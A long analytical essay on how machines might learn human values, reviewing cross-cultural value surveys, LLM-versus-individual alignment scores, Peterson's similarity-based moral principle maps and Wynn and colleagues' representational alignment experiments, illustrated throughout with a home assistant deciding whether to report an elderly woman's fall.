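The value circle was more consistent across groups. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled all the groups, the 19 values appeared on the map in exactly the predicted order. All 49 groups closely matched the pooled map on its first axis and 40 did on its second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the questionnaire on 9,590 people in China and found that it measured the 19 values consistently. A machine used in a new country could therefore reuse the rough arrangement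 of values with more confidence than the average scores.

Comparisons between fewer, more similar countries are somewhat safer. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) discusses an earlier study of students and other volunteers in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. That study found scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values, but for most of them only in some of the countries or for some of the questions. For personal security, for example, it held in six countries but not in Israel or Switzerland.

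Tradition and both kinds of conformity failed the scalar test in all eight countries. Differences between countries may therefore be hardest to interpret for conformity, the value that Fischer and Schwartz considered most likely to reflect a shared culture.

### How much failed tests matter

The usual test requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across countries, which is almost never true when there are many countries. Some researchers think this test rules out useful comparisons because of trivial differences. One proposal is to accept partial invariance, which requires only two questions per value to work identically everywhere. Another is to test for approximate invariance, which allows small differences in every loading and intercept as long as they average out to zero.

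Cieciuch and colleagues applied the approximate test to the data from the eight countries, and all 19 values passed. For 16 of them, they allowed the differences a variance of 0.01, so about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. They had to double this variance for stimulation, achievement and humility, even though stimulation had passed the exact test in full in all eight countries. The two tests measure fit differently, so the approximate test isn't just a more lenient version of the exact one.

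Whether a difference of 0.2 is small depends on the comparison. It would hardly affect the conclusion that people everywhere value caring for others more than power. But the middle half of national averages for personal security falls within a range narrower than 0.2. Errors in different questions would partly cancel out, though. Cieciuch and colleagues ask whether their allowances were too liberal, and say it is too early to abandon the exact test.

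National averages also correlate with other facts about countries, which is good evidence that they contain real information. For example, embeddedness scores are related to birth rates and democracy, which would be surprising if the scores mostly reflected translation errors. But the questions may work differently depending on a country's level of development, as they seem to for self-enhancement, and this could inflate such correlations. So I would trust large differences in national averages more than small ones, but I wouldn't trust either enough to set a trade-off weight.

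### The same value, different actions

A questionnaire can pass every test of invariance and still fail to measure a difference that matters for machine value learning. Two people may understand "it is important to her to live in secure surroundings" in the same way and care about it equally, but have different actions in mind. One thinks of locking the door, and the other of having relatives nearby who know how she is.

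Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, tested whether countries differ more in the actions people consider typical of a value than in how important people consider the value. In their first study, of 630 people, students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom gave meaningfully different examples of behaviour for several values. With only students from three countries, the study doesn't show how common such differences are.

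These people differ in their grounding, the rule that scores how far each action serves a value. If the woman thinks of security as having relatives who know how she is, calling her daughter serves it well. If she thinks of it as a locked door and a working alarm, the call adds little. Her importance score for security could be 5 in either case, so an assistant that learned its grounding in one country could misjudge her even with a perfectly accurate score.

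### Comparing language models with people

Researchers often evaluate language models by giving them survey questions and comparing their answers with national averages. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared models with individual respondents. They used the answers that 50,116 people in 30 countries gave to the European Social Survey of 2023–24, including the 21 portrait questions. They put the same questions in English to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral (one Mistral model counts twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort). They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer.

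Wightman and colleagues calculated an alignment score for each question by dividing the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers, then subtracting the result from 1. If the woman answers 6 on a six-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. They averaged these scores over the questions that all the models answered. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

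A high average doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares people's values. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief. The gap between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria, was 0.09, while the widest gap between groups within a single social category was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. The differences between countries hardly shrank, so the make-up of their populations doesn't explain them.

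Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variance in individuals' alignment scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much, and country and these characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. On the 21 portrait questions, country explained a much smaller share for six of the ten models. The other questions cover attitudes to topics such as same-sex couples, which national politics and media probably influence more.

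These percentages measure how closely people match a model, not how much people's values vary. If a model answers 4, a person who answers 2 and one who answers 6 get the same alignment score, even though they differ more from each other than from the model.

Alignment scores compare raw answers, so they also depend on measurement invariance. A half-point difference in the intercept of a six-point question can change its score by 0.08. If every question in one country shifted this much, always away from the model's answers, that would produce nearly the whole gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Such a consistent shift is unlikely, but smaller ones could account for part of the gap. Wightman and colleagues checked whether people in some groups chose more extreme answers, and found this did not explain their main results. Their check would not detect a translation that moves everyone's answers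 in one direction.

### Predicting one person's answers

A longer list of facts about a person might reveal more about her values than her nationality does. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested this with IndieValueCatalog, a dataset that turns the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave a language model some information about a person and asked it to choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people, with three sets of questions for each person.

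| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

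The demographic facts came from up to 31 questions on topics such as immigration status. They helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 of the person's own answers did, but adding them to those answers made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information cannot replace a description of a person's values.

The last two rows complicate this conclusion. Given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than a method that always chose the most popular answer. Its low accuracy therefore reflects the limits of a 2024 model as well as the variety of human values. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 73.6% after Jiang and colleagues trained it on other respondents' answers. They did not report results for a comparable method that matched people by demographics alone, so better use of demographic facts might also have contributed to that accuracy.

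The best simple method found the respondents who shared the most answers with the person and chose the most popular answer among them. A home assistant could do this separately for the woman and her daughter, so its predictions for them could differ even though they share a family and country. It would still get about one answer in four wrong.

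## Can judged similarity between moral cases tell a machine which principle applies?

Even with an accurate value profile, the home assistant would have to work out what the woman's priorities mean for a fall she wants to keep quiet. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a method that doesn't use priorities. People judge how morally similar whole situations are, and a machine treats a new situation like the clear-cut one it most resembles.

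### Principles as regions on a map

The method starts from Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike. It also borrows from the theory of conceptual spaces, in which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. Colours, for example, fit into a space whose dimensions are hue, intensity and lightness, where ice blue lies closer to light blue than to mahogany red. The theory offers an explanation of how children learn concepts so quickly. A child who knows a few typical birds and fish can classify a penguin as a bird because it is more like a crow than like any of the fish.

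In *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"), Peterson (2017) replaced the colours with cases, short descriptions of situations that call for a moral choice. People rate how similar the cases are morally, and MDS turns their ratings into a map. In what he calls paradigm cases, it is clear which moral principle applies. Any other case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest on the map. This divides the map into one region per principle, with borders halfway between neighbouring paradigm cases (a Voronoi division).

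Peterson uses five principles for technology. Each gives a condition that a use of technology must meet to be morally right:

- cost-benefit: its net benefit to everyone affected is greater than that of any alternative
- precautionary: people take reasonable precautions against uncertain but non-negligible threats
- sustainability: it doesn't significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term
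- autonomy: it doesn't make the people affected less free or independent
- fairness: it doesn't create unfair inequalities among the people affected

Ethicists usually expect people to weigh such principles against one another, but Peterson complains that nobody can say clearly what this weighing involves. In a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea (2019) notes that in Peterson's method the nearest principle ideally decides the case and the others don't count. A machine that used the method would therefore need no trade-off weights. Peterson also claims that programmers could build the method into a machine without specifying a utility function beforehand. They would still have to choose the principles and the paradigm cases, which determine where the borders between principles fall.

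### The fall on a small map

Suppose a map has only two principles. The paradigm case for autonomy, at (0, 0), is internet censorship in China. The paradigm case for precaution, at (4, 0), is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers ignored an engineer's unproven warning about a seal. People's similarity judgements put the woman's fall at (1.5, 1).

The fall is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, from the censorship case and √(2.5² + 1²), or about 2.7, from Challenger. The censorship case is closer, so the autonomy principle applies and the assistant should keep quiet. If the woman had just started taking blood thinners, which make any fall more dangerous, people might judge the case more similar to Challenger and put it at (2.5, 1). The two distances would then swap, and the assistant should call the daughter.

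A principle can also have more than one paradigm case. Suppose precaution has a second one at (3, 1.5), about whether to ban a solvent that causes cancer in animals but may not in people. The original fall is only about 1.6 from this case. Precaution applies if the assistant compares the censorship case with the solvent case, and autonomy applies if it uses Challenger for the comparison instead. Peterson treats such cases as a moral grey zone, in which an action can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

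This doesn't much help an assistant that must either call or not call. In *The Ethics of Technology*, another review of the book, Shrader-Frechette writes that Peterson allows people in such conflicts to choose at random, as long as each principle "gets its due". She objects that a method for practical ethics should assess a conflict rather than dismiss it.

Peterson tried the method on ten cases with 583 of his students at Texas A&M University. Almost 90% of them chose the precautionary principle for Challenger. He placed each principle's paradigm case at the centre of the cases to which most students applied that principle. Eight of the ten cases fell in the right region, and two precautionary cases fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. This was a lenient test because each case helped to set the position of its own paradigm case. Sustainability and fairness seem to have had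 only one case each, which set the paradigm case's position by itself and so had to fall in the right region.

A group of 240 philosophers judged similarity nearly the same way as the students. But the philosophers did not always agree about which cases were clear-cut. Shea points out that only 41% of them applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that Peterson considers a paradigm case for it.

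### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette argues that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare the cases by how catastrophic their consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. She sees little justification for averaging their answers, because they are about different things.

For example, one of the later cases concerns a SpaceX launch site that puts a small Texan village at risk without compensation. Someone who thinks about explosions might rate its similarity to Challenger at 6 out of 7, while someone who thinks about who bears the risk and who profits might rate it at 2. Averaging the two ratings gives 4, which is neither person's view.

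Peterson doubts that people can compare cases accurately along dimensions a researcher has fixed in advance. In his method, people just rate similarity, and the researcher interprets the dimensions of the resulting map afterwards. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, we have no reason to trust their judgements when no respect is named.

Lokhorst (2018) raises the same objection in a third review, *Martin Peterson*, and lists more than a hundred virtues that people might have in mind when they compare cases. He also asks why there should be five principles, and why these five, since four or six would divide the map just as well. If nobody has given the home assistant a principle about keeping confidences, the woman's request will still have a nearest paradigm case, and the assistant will apply the wrong principle without any sign of trouble. An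 unusually large distance to every paradigm case could serve as a warning, but someone would have to set the threshold.

Other methods that learn from cases have a similar problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses proposals to give AI models a collection of decided cases to use in deciding new ones. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, so the difficulty is finding the ways that matter. The current proposals include no method for finding them.

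### An experiment with 475 students

In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested whether people share a mental map of moral cases. They wrote or selected ten cases, two for each of five principles, and tried to avoid superficial similarities within each pair. For instance, the autonomy cases were Chinese internet censorship and a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.

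A total of 475 engineering students completed the survey. They rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs from 1 to 7 and chose a principle for each case, with "none of the principles" as an option. In Survey A they chose the principles first, while in Survey B they rated similarity first, before seeing the principles. Verheyen and Peterson excluded students who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted making too little effort, which left 173 in Survey A and 219 in Survey B.

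The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case:

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it (A, B) | Most common other answer (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety improvements | Cost-benefit | 58%, 68% | Precautionary (27%, 22%) |
| Cost of carbon emissions | Cost-benefit | 46%, 55% | Sustainability (33%, 27%) |
| Challenger | Precautionary | 86%, 82% | None (6%, 11%) |
| Suspected carcinogen | Precautionary | 86%, 79% | Sustainability (6%, 7%) |
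| Florida water project | Sustainability | 75%, 76% | Cost-benefit (13%, 10%) |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73%, 76% | Cost-benefit (15%, 14%) |
| Censorship in China | Autonomy | 83%, 81% | Fairness (10%, 11%) |
| Fracking in Denton | Autonomy | 69%, 78% | Sustainability (12%), fairness (10%) |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65%, 66% | Cost-benefit (19%, 14%) |
| SpaceX launch site | Fairness | 62%, 59% | Autonomy (17%, 23%) |

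Yet only 9% of the students chose the intended principle for all ten cases. Both results can be true because different students disagreed with the majority on different cases. The average student chose the intended principle for about seven of the ten cases. If the choices had been independent, only about 3% of students would have chosen it for all ten.

The similarity ratings followed the same pattern. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99 in both surveys, but the ratings of two individual students correlated at only 0.29 on average in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Verheyen and Peterson used to calculate reliability, links the two figures. If *r* is the average correlation between two people and *n* is the number of people, then

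reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 173 people and a correlation of 0.29, this gives 50.2/50.9, or about 0.99. With 17 people it gives 0.87, close to the 0.88 that Verheyen and Peterson found when they drew random samples of that size. The 0.99 means that another large group of similar students would produce almost the same averages, because individual differences mostly cancel out, as in the averaged maps of values, though any one student may disagree with those averages.

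The high reliability doesn't fully answer Shrader-Frechette, though Verheyen and Peterson take it as evidence against her. Suppose half the students judged only by catastrophe and the other half only by fairness, and the two standards were unrelated. The judgments of two randomly chosen students would correlate at about 0.5 on average, higher than in the experiment. Every large sample would contain the same two halves, so the average judgments would be extremely reliable, yet they would be the kind of mixture she objects to. The reliability does rule out that the students answered at random or that each had an entirely private standard.

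The maps provide better evidence. The two cases for each principle were close together, even in Survey B, where the students had not yet seen the principles. This is hard to explain unless many students noticed the features that Verheyen and Peterson had in mind.

The wording of the cases may have helped, though. Shrader-Frechette had complained that Peterson's earlier case descriptions were so thin that they practically determined the answer. One about greenhouse gases left out both costs and fairness to poorer countries. In the new experiment, the Denton case ends with the question of whether it was right to restrict the property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom", the three things the autonomy principle protects. The censorship case also includes a question about limits on people's freedom. Students could have matched these words to the principle without much moral reflection.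 Real situations don't come with such hints, and when the woman falls, nobody tells the assistant whether the issue is freedom or danger.

### Personal weights on a shared map

Individual differences scaling, or INDSCAL, allows for people who judge similarity by different standards. It finds one map for the whole group and gives each person a weight for each dimension. Multiplying the positions on a dimension by a person's weight stretches or shrinks the map in that direction. A large weight means that differences on that dimension strongly affect the person's similarity judgments.

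Suppose one dimension is uncertainty about danger and the other is freedom. The fall differs from the censorship case by 2 on uncertainty and 1 on freedom, and from Challenger by 1 on uncertainty and 2 on freedom. On the group map, it is about 2.2 from both. If the daughter's weights are 1.5 for uncertainty and 0.5 for freedom, the fall is 3.0 from the censorship case and 1.8 from Challenger, so she would apply the precautionary principle. If her mother's weights are reversed, the distances are reversed too, and she would apply the autonomy principle even though they share the same group map.

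These weights describe only how much a person notices certain differences when comparing cases, so they are not trade-off weights. Peterson interpreted the three dimensions in his data as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea found this plausible but wanted more argument for it.

When Verheyen and Peterson applied INDSCAL, the group maps closely resembled the maps drawn from average ratings. No student had weights near zero, which Verheyen and Peterson took to mean that everyone's answers were somewhat related to the shared map. This is weak evidence, because even a student who answered at random would probably get sizeable weights. Dissimilarities are always positive, so the program has to spread the cases out to fit them.

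How well the shared map fits each student after this stretching is more informative. Students whose ratings fitted it worst also tended to choose more unintended principles, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Some may have had a different moral outlook, and others may just have been careless in both tasks.

### How firm the borders are

The autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together on the two-dimensional maps, and only a third dimension separated them. Verheyen and Peterson suggest that the map may have needed another dimension, or that four principles might be enough. The choice would affect the home assistant because an autonomy principle would have it consider whether sharing the woman's secret could wrong her by reducing her control over her life, while a fairness principle would have it consider how she fares compared with other people.

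The maps also depended on having two cases per principle. Verheyen and Peterson used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the dissimilarities among the pairs of cases and draws a new map each time. If the real data don't fit a map clearly better than the shuffled data do, the apparent structure could be due to chance. The maps of all ten cases passed easily, but most of the 32 possible maps with one case per principle failed.

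The test is hard to pass with only five cases because a map of so few is easy to fit. In three dimensions, the program can adjust nine numbers to match only ten dissimilarities, so even shuffled data fit well. These failures alone don't show that the principles have no stable arrangement. However, the full maps also represented small dissimilarities better than large ones. Verheyen and Peterson conclude that most of the structure is local and comes from the closeness of the two cases within each pair.

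This is a problem for the Voronoi division because its borders depend on the distances between the paradigm cases of different principles. If those distances are uncertain, the borders are too. A machine could be fairly confident about a case that closely resembles a paradigm case, but much less confident about one that lies between two principles, where it most needs guidance.

All ten cases in the experiment were meant to be typical of a principle, so the experiment didn't test how well the method handles a hard new case. To find out, researchers could have one group place difficult cases on the map and ask another group which principle applies to each case.

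The method also needs many people. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, 41% of the two-dimensional maps from Survey A and 30% of those from Survey B failed the permutation test or a similar comparison with random numbers. With 80 students, only 6% and 3% failed. The assistant therefore couldn't build a dependable map from one woman's answers. It might start with a map from a large group and estimate her weights, but it would probably still misjudge many individuals, because the students differed so much from one another.

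### From similar cases to the right action

Shea argues that the need to weigh principles comes back in other forms, such as disagreements about which paradigm case is most similar. Verheyen and Peterson concede much of this. They say their model doesn't capture how people balance conflicting principles, and that similarity judgements describe the situation after that balancing. Someone who says the fall is more like censorship than like Challenger may already have decided that the woman's independence outweighs the danger.

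The assistant then learns the result of the balancing but not the weights used. If the risk of a serious fall doubled, it could recalculate if it knew the trade-off weight. With only the map, it would have to ask people to compare the changed case with the others, or guess how far the case had moved on the map.

Even the right principle doesn't always determine the right action. The precautionary principle calls for "reasonable" measures against "non-negligible" threats, and Shrader-Frechette objects that such words leave the hard questions unanswered. Calling the daughter might be a reasonable measure, but so might an alarm that only the woman controls. The assistant still needs a grounding to score how well each option protects her.

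Verheyen and Peterson, like Gabriel, accept that descriptive findings alone can't show what anyone ought to do. To apply their results to new cases, they add the premise that people's similarity judgements are, on average, reasonably accurate. The experiment doesn't support this premise, because a reliability of 0.99 shows only that the judgements were consistent, and they could be just as consistent if people shared a moral mistake.

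Verheyen and Peterson also suggest checking whether people apply the same principle to cases they consider morally similar, a use that doesn't depend on this premise. The assistant could do this without a map. If the woman says that hiding a fall and hiding missed tablets are much the same, but wants her daughter to know only about the tablets, the assistant can ask her what the difference is. She may change her mind about one of them, or name a difference that the assistant had missed.

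## Does a human-like sense of similarity help a machine learn values?

Peterson's method uses similarity to choose a principle. A learning machine can also use similarity to apply feedback about one action to similar ones. If the woman scolds the home assistant for telling her daughter about the fall, the assistant should infer that she wouldn't want her daughter to hear about the missed tablets either. If its judgments of similarity match hers, one scolding could prevent several mistakes.

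Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They imagine a robot that is penalized for stealing candy and should conclude that it mustn't do other harmful things, before it has tried them. They use the term "representational alignment" for the agreement between a machine's similarities and those of people. To measure it, they list the similarity of every pair of actions, once for the machine and once for people, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. The human list comes from direct judgements of how alike two actions are, not from correlations between survey answers.

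In the first version of the paper (2023), Wynn and colleagues called representational alignment "a necessary condition" for a machine to conform to human values. By 2024 they called it helpful but not sufficient. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defends a similarly strong claim about machines that infer values from behaviour. If such a machine ignores the concepts a person uses to understand her situation, it can systematically get her values wrong. For example, the woman may leave her alarm pendant indoors when she gardens because she thinks of it as part of the flat, and the machine may wrongly infer that she cares little about safety.

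### From a similarity table to a prediction

A learning algorithm can generalise from a table of pairwise similarities, called a kernel. One such algorithm, Gaussian process regression, assumes that similar actions tend to get similar ratings. In its simplest form, it predicts a neutral rating of 0 for every action until it receives feedback.

Suppose the woman rates two things the assistant did. Telling her daughter about the fall gets *y*₁ = −2, and telling her doctor gets *y*₂ = −1. The assistant now has to predict her rating for telling the daughter about the missed tablets. This new action has a similarity of *c* = 0.75 to each of the rated ones, which have a similarity of *p* = 0.5 to each other. The algorithm first finds two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, that reproduce the ratings it already has:

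*w*₁ + *p* × *w*₂ = *y*₁

*p* × *w*₁ + *w*₂ = *y*₂

Its prediction for the new action is *c* × *w*₁ + *c* × *w*₂. Adding the two equations shows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ = (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*), so

prediction = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

This gives 0.75 × (−3) / 1.5 = −1.5, so the assistant should keep quiet about the tablets.

Dividing by 1 + *p* keeps the algorithm from counting the same evidence twice. From the first rating alone, the algorithm would have predicted 0.5 × (−2) = −1 for telling the doctor, which is the rating the woman gave. The second rating therefore adds no new information, and *w*₂ is 0.

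If the assistant misjudges *c* as 0.5, the prediction weakens to −1.0. If it misjudges *p* as 0.25, the prediction becomes −1.8. The assistant would then have expected only −0.5 for telling the doctor, so it would treat the actual −1 as new evidence that the woman dislikes such reports. An error of 0.25 in *c* moves the prediction by 0.5, while the same error in *p* moves it by 0.3.

Language models can make the first kind of mistake. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test that compared moral ratings of a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves with ratings of one who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 for the first to −0.32 for the second, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose slightly from 3.7 to 3.81. A learner that treated the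 two actions as nearly identical would carry praise for the first over to the second.

### The assumptions behind the theory

Wynn and colleagues used this kind of calculation to argue that predictions get worse as representational alignment falls. They treated the entries in each similarity table as independent random numbers and assumed that both tables have the same average and spread. The typical gap between matching entries is then proportional to √(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between the tables. At a correlation of 0.4, about the highest any language model reached in their study, the gap is only 23% smaller than it would be for unrelated tables.

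Real similarities are not independent. If the fall is like the missed tablets and the tablets are like a skipped meal, the fall is probably somewhat like the skipped meal. The method requires some consistency of this kind. In the example, the variance, which measures the uncertainty left in the prediction, is 1 − 2*c*²/(1 + *p*), or 0.25. But if an action has a similarity of 0.75 to two others that have nothing in common (*c* = 0.75, *p* = 0), much as Cuba resembled both Jamaica and Russia in Tversky's example, the formula gives −0.125, which is impossible for a variance. Human judgements can produce similarity tables like this, and a programmer would have to adjust them before using the method.

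Wynn and colleagues also concluded that misjudging *c* does more damage than misjudging *p*, however many actions people have rated. This is true in the example, but their general formula doesn't match their two-action formula when there are two actions. Solving the equations for *n* equally similar actions gives a prediction of *c* × (sum of ratings) / (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*). With 25 ratings that average −1.5, *c* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.5, misjudging *c* by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.29. Overestimating *p* by 0.1 moves it by 0.27, and underestimating it by the same amount moves it by 0.39. So the theory alone doesn't show which mistake is worse.

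### A simulation that contains the answer

The first experiment was a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The options were 50 imaginary actions, each with a moral score between −3 and 3. In each round, the agent chose from ten of them, and its reward was the chosen action's score plus random noise. It used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible score for each action from its current beliefs and taking the action with the highest draw. This makes it try uncertain actions as well as promising ones. The run ended when the agent had chosen the best available action five times in a row.

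In an earlier version of the paper, Wynn and colleagues give the similarity of two actions as 6 minus the difference between their moral scores. To lower an agent's representational alignment, they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recalculated the similarities.

They did this more than 2,300 times with three learning algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, alignment had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 with average reward, −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral actions, and −0.61 to −0.74 with the number of rounds needed. When alignment was low enough, the agents did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity.

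But the similarities came from the moral scores themselves. If the agent learns that one action scores 3 and that another has a similarity of 4 to it, the second action must score exactly 1. An accurate rating of one top-scoring action would reveal all the other scores through the similarity table. The simulation therefore can't show whether human similarity judgements contain useful moral information, but it does show that these algorithms benefit from a good table and can do worse with a bad table than with none.

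### Fifty written actions

The second experiment used real judgements from 400 English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the justice section of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. The actions included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and asking a police officer for directions.

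Half the participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each rated 140 of the 1,225 pairs, so every pair got more than 20 ratings. The question didn't specify in what respect to compare the actions, so Shrader-Frechette's objection to Peterson applies here too. The other 200 rated individual actions on one of ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers tested morality first.

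Wynn and colleagues then gave the learning agent 20 different similarity tables. Sixteen came from embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, and four came from asking OpenAI's GPT models to rate each pair. The tables' representational alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. With each table, the agent learned from 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers ran this 100 times per table and counted an action as immoral if people rated it below 50 on average.

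On the new actions, more aligned tables led to higher moral scores (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer immoral choices (−0.69). During learning, they also led to higher scores (0.36), but to slightly more immoral choices (0.14). This increase is a problem for the paper's claim that human-like similarity helps a machine learn safely. Wynn and colleagues explain that the more aligned agents took more actions just below the cutoff of 50 but far fewer that people considered very bad. If so, a count of immoral actions is a poor measure of harm. The result also depends on the set-up, since the correlation with immoral actions was −0.31 in the earlier version, where the agent could learn from all 50 actions for at most 250 rounds.

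The length of the learning phase probably matters. In 1,000 rounds, an agent tries each of 25 actions 40 times on average, so it soon has direct feedback on most of them and hardly needs similarity. The paper's motivation is that people won't give hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback. The woman would lose patience long before then, so the first few dozen rounds would be the best test of an assistant like hers.

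Correlations across models can't show that human-like similarities improve performance, because a model with more human-like similarities may be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues addressed this by gradually blending each model's similarity table with the human one. Performance improved for every model, which is stronger evidence because only the table changed.

They also built a deliberately poor table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. An agent learning morality took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds with this table and 38 with the human table. On the new actions, the numbers were 438 and 18. Description length is a very weak baseline, though, so the drop from 594 to 38 doesn't show how much the assistant would gain from a table slightly more human-like than the one it has.

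The reported significance levels overstate the evidence about models in general. Most of the correlations, including some as small as 0.13, have a *p*-value below 0.0001. Twenty tables are too few to give such a small correlation that *p*-value, so the calculation must have counted repeated runs with the same table as separate evidence. Repeated runs make the result for each table more precise, but they don't add new models.

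### Ten aspects of value

Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment for nine other qualities, using the same human similarity judgements each time. A "bad" action was again one that scored below 50. The table shows how representational alignment correlated with each result:

| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
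| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

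More aligned tables led to better choices among new actions for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, and Wynn and colleagues suggest that what counts as difficult varies too much from person to person. During learning, the number of bad actions fell as alignment rose for only six qualities, and the correlations were weak.

For the same nine qualities, performance on new actions depended most on the similarities between the new actions and the ones the agent had learned from. For morality, alignment correlated with reward at 0.77 when the researchers measured it only on pairs of one new and one learned action, and at 0.50 when they measured it only on pairs of learned actions. So in these experiments *c* mattered more than *p*, though the general formula doesn't guarantee it.

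The ten qualities probably aren't independent tests. Someone who thinks refusing to pay a taxi driver is immoral will usually also think it is unfair, dishonest and lacking in integrity. People may also judge two actions as similar partly because both seem wrong. The human table would then contain some of the answer, though much less than the simulated one did. Researchers could check this by measuring how well the difference between two actions' moral ratings predicts their judged similarity.

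Even the full human table didn't always make the agent reliable. On new actions, the agent made only 3 unfair choices in 1,000 rounds, but 410 that people rated as lacking compassion. One similarity table can't work equally well for every value, because actions that are alike in fairness may differ in kindness. In the woman's case, telling the daughter and telling the doctor might be equally good for her safety, but one might intrude on her independence much more than the other.

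### What the task leaves out

The agent learned a grounding but no trade-off weights, because each run had a single score to maximise and no second value to conflict with it. An assistant could use the method twice, once to estimate how much each action protects the woman and once to estimate how much it limits her independence. It would still need another way to decide between keeping quiet and calling.

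Each choice in the task also earns its reward immediately and doesn't affect later choices, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn value systems for sequential decisions. A phone call about a fall could lead the daughter to press her mother to leave the flat. The call might seem similar to a reminder about tablets if the assistant considers only the call itself, but quite different if it also considers the consequences.

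Wynn and colleagues present the task as a model of personalisation, but the agent learned the average ratings of 20 people from the average similarity judgements of other people. If the woman and her daughter disagree about which actions are alike, a table of average judgements could mislead the assistant about both of them. The researchers leave individual and cultural differences to future work.

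Collecting the similarities also takes a lot of work. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, but 1,000 actions make 499,500, which would require about ten million ratings at 20 per pair. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) discusses less laborious methods, such as asking whether one item is more similar to a second or a third and having an algorithm choose the most informative questions.

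### Tests on later language models

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models, all versions of GPT-4, Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, play the game by reading descriptions of the actions and past rewards. Alignment was only weakly correlated with reward (0.10) and with immoral actions (−0.16). The models had little room to improve, since most averaged less than one immoral action per run and the worst averaged 2.9. They had presumably learned in training that stealing is wrong. A useful test for current models would need values they can't predict, such as whether this particular woman minds her doctor knowing about the fall.

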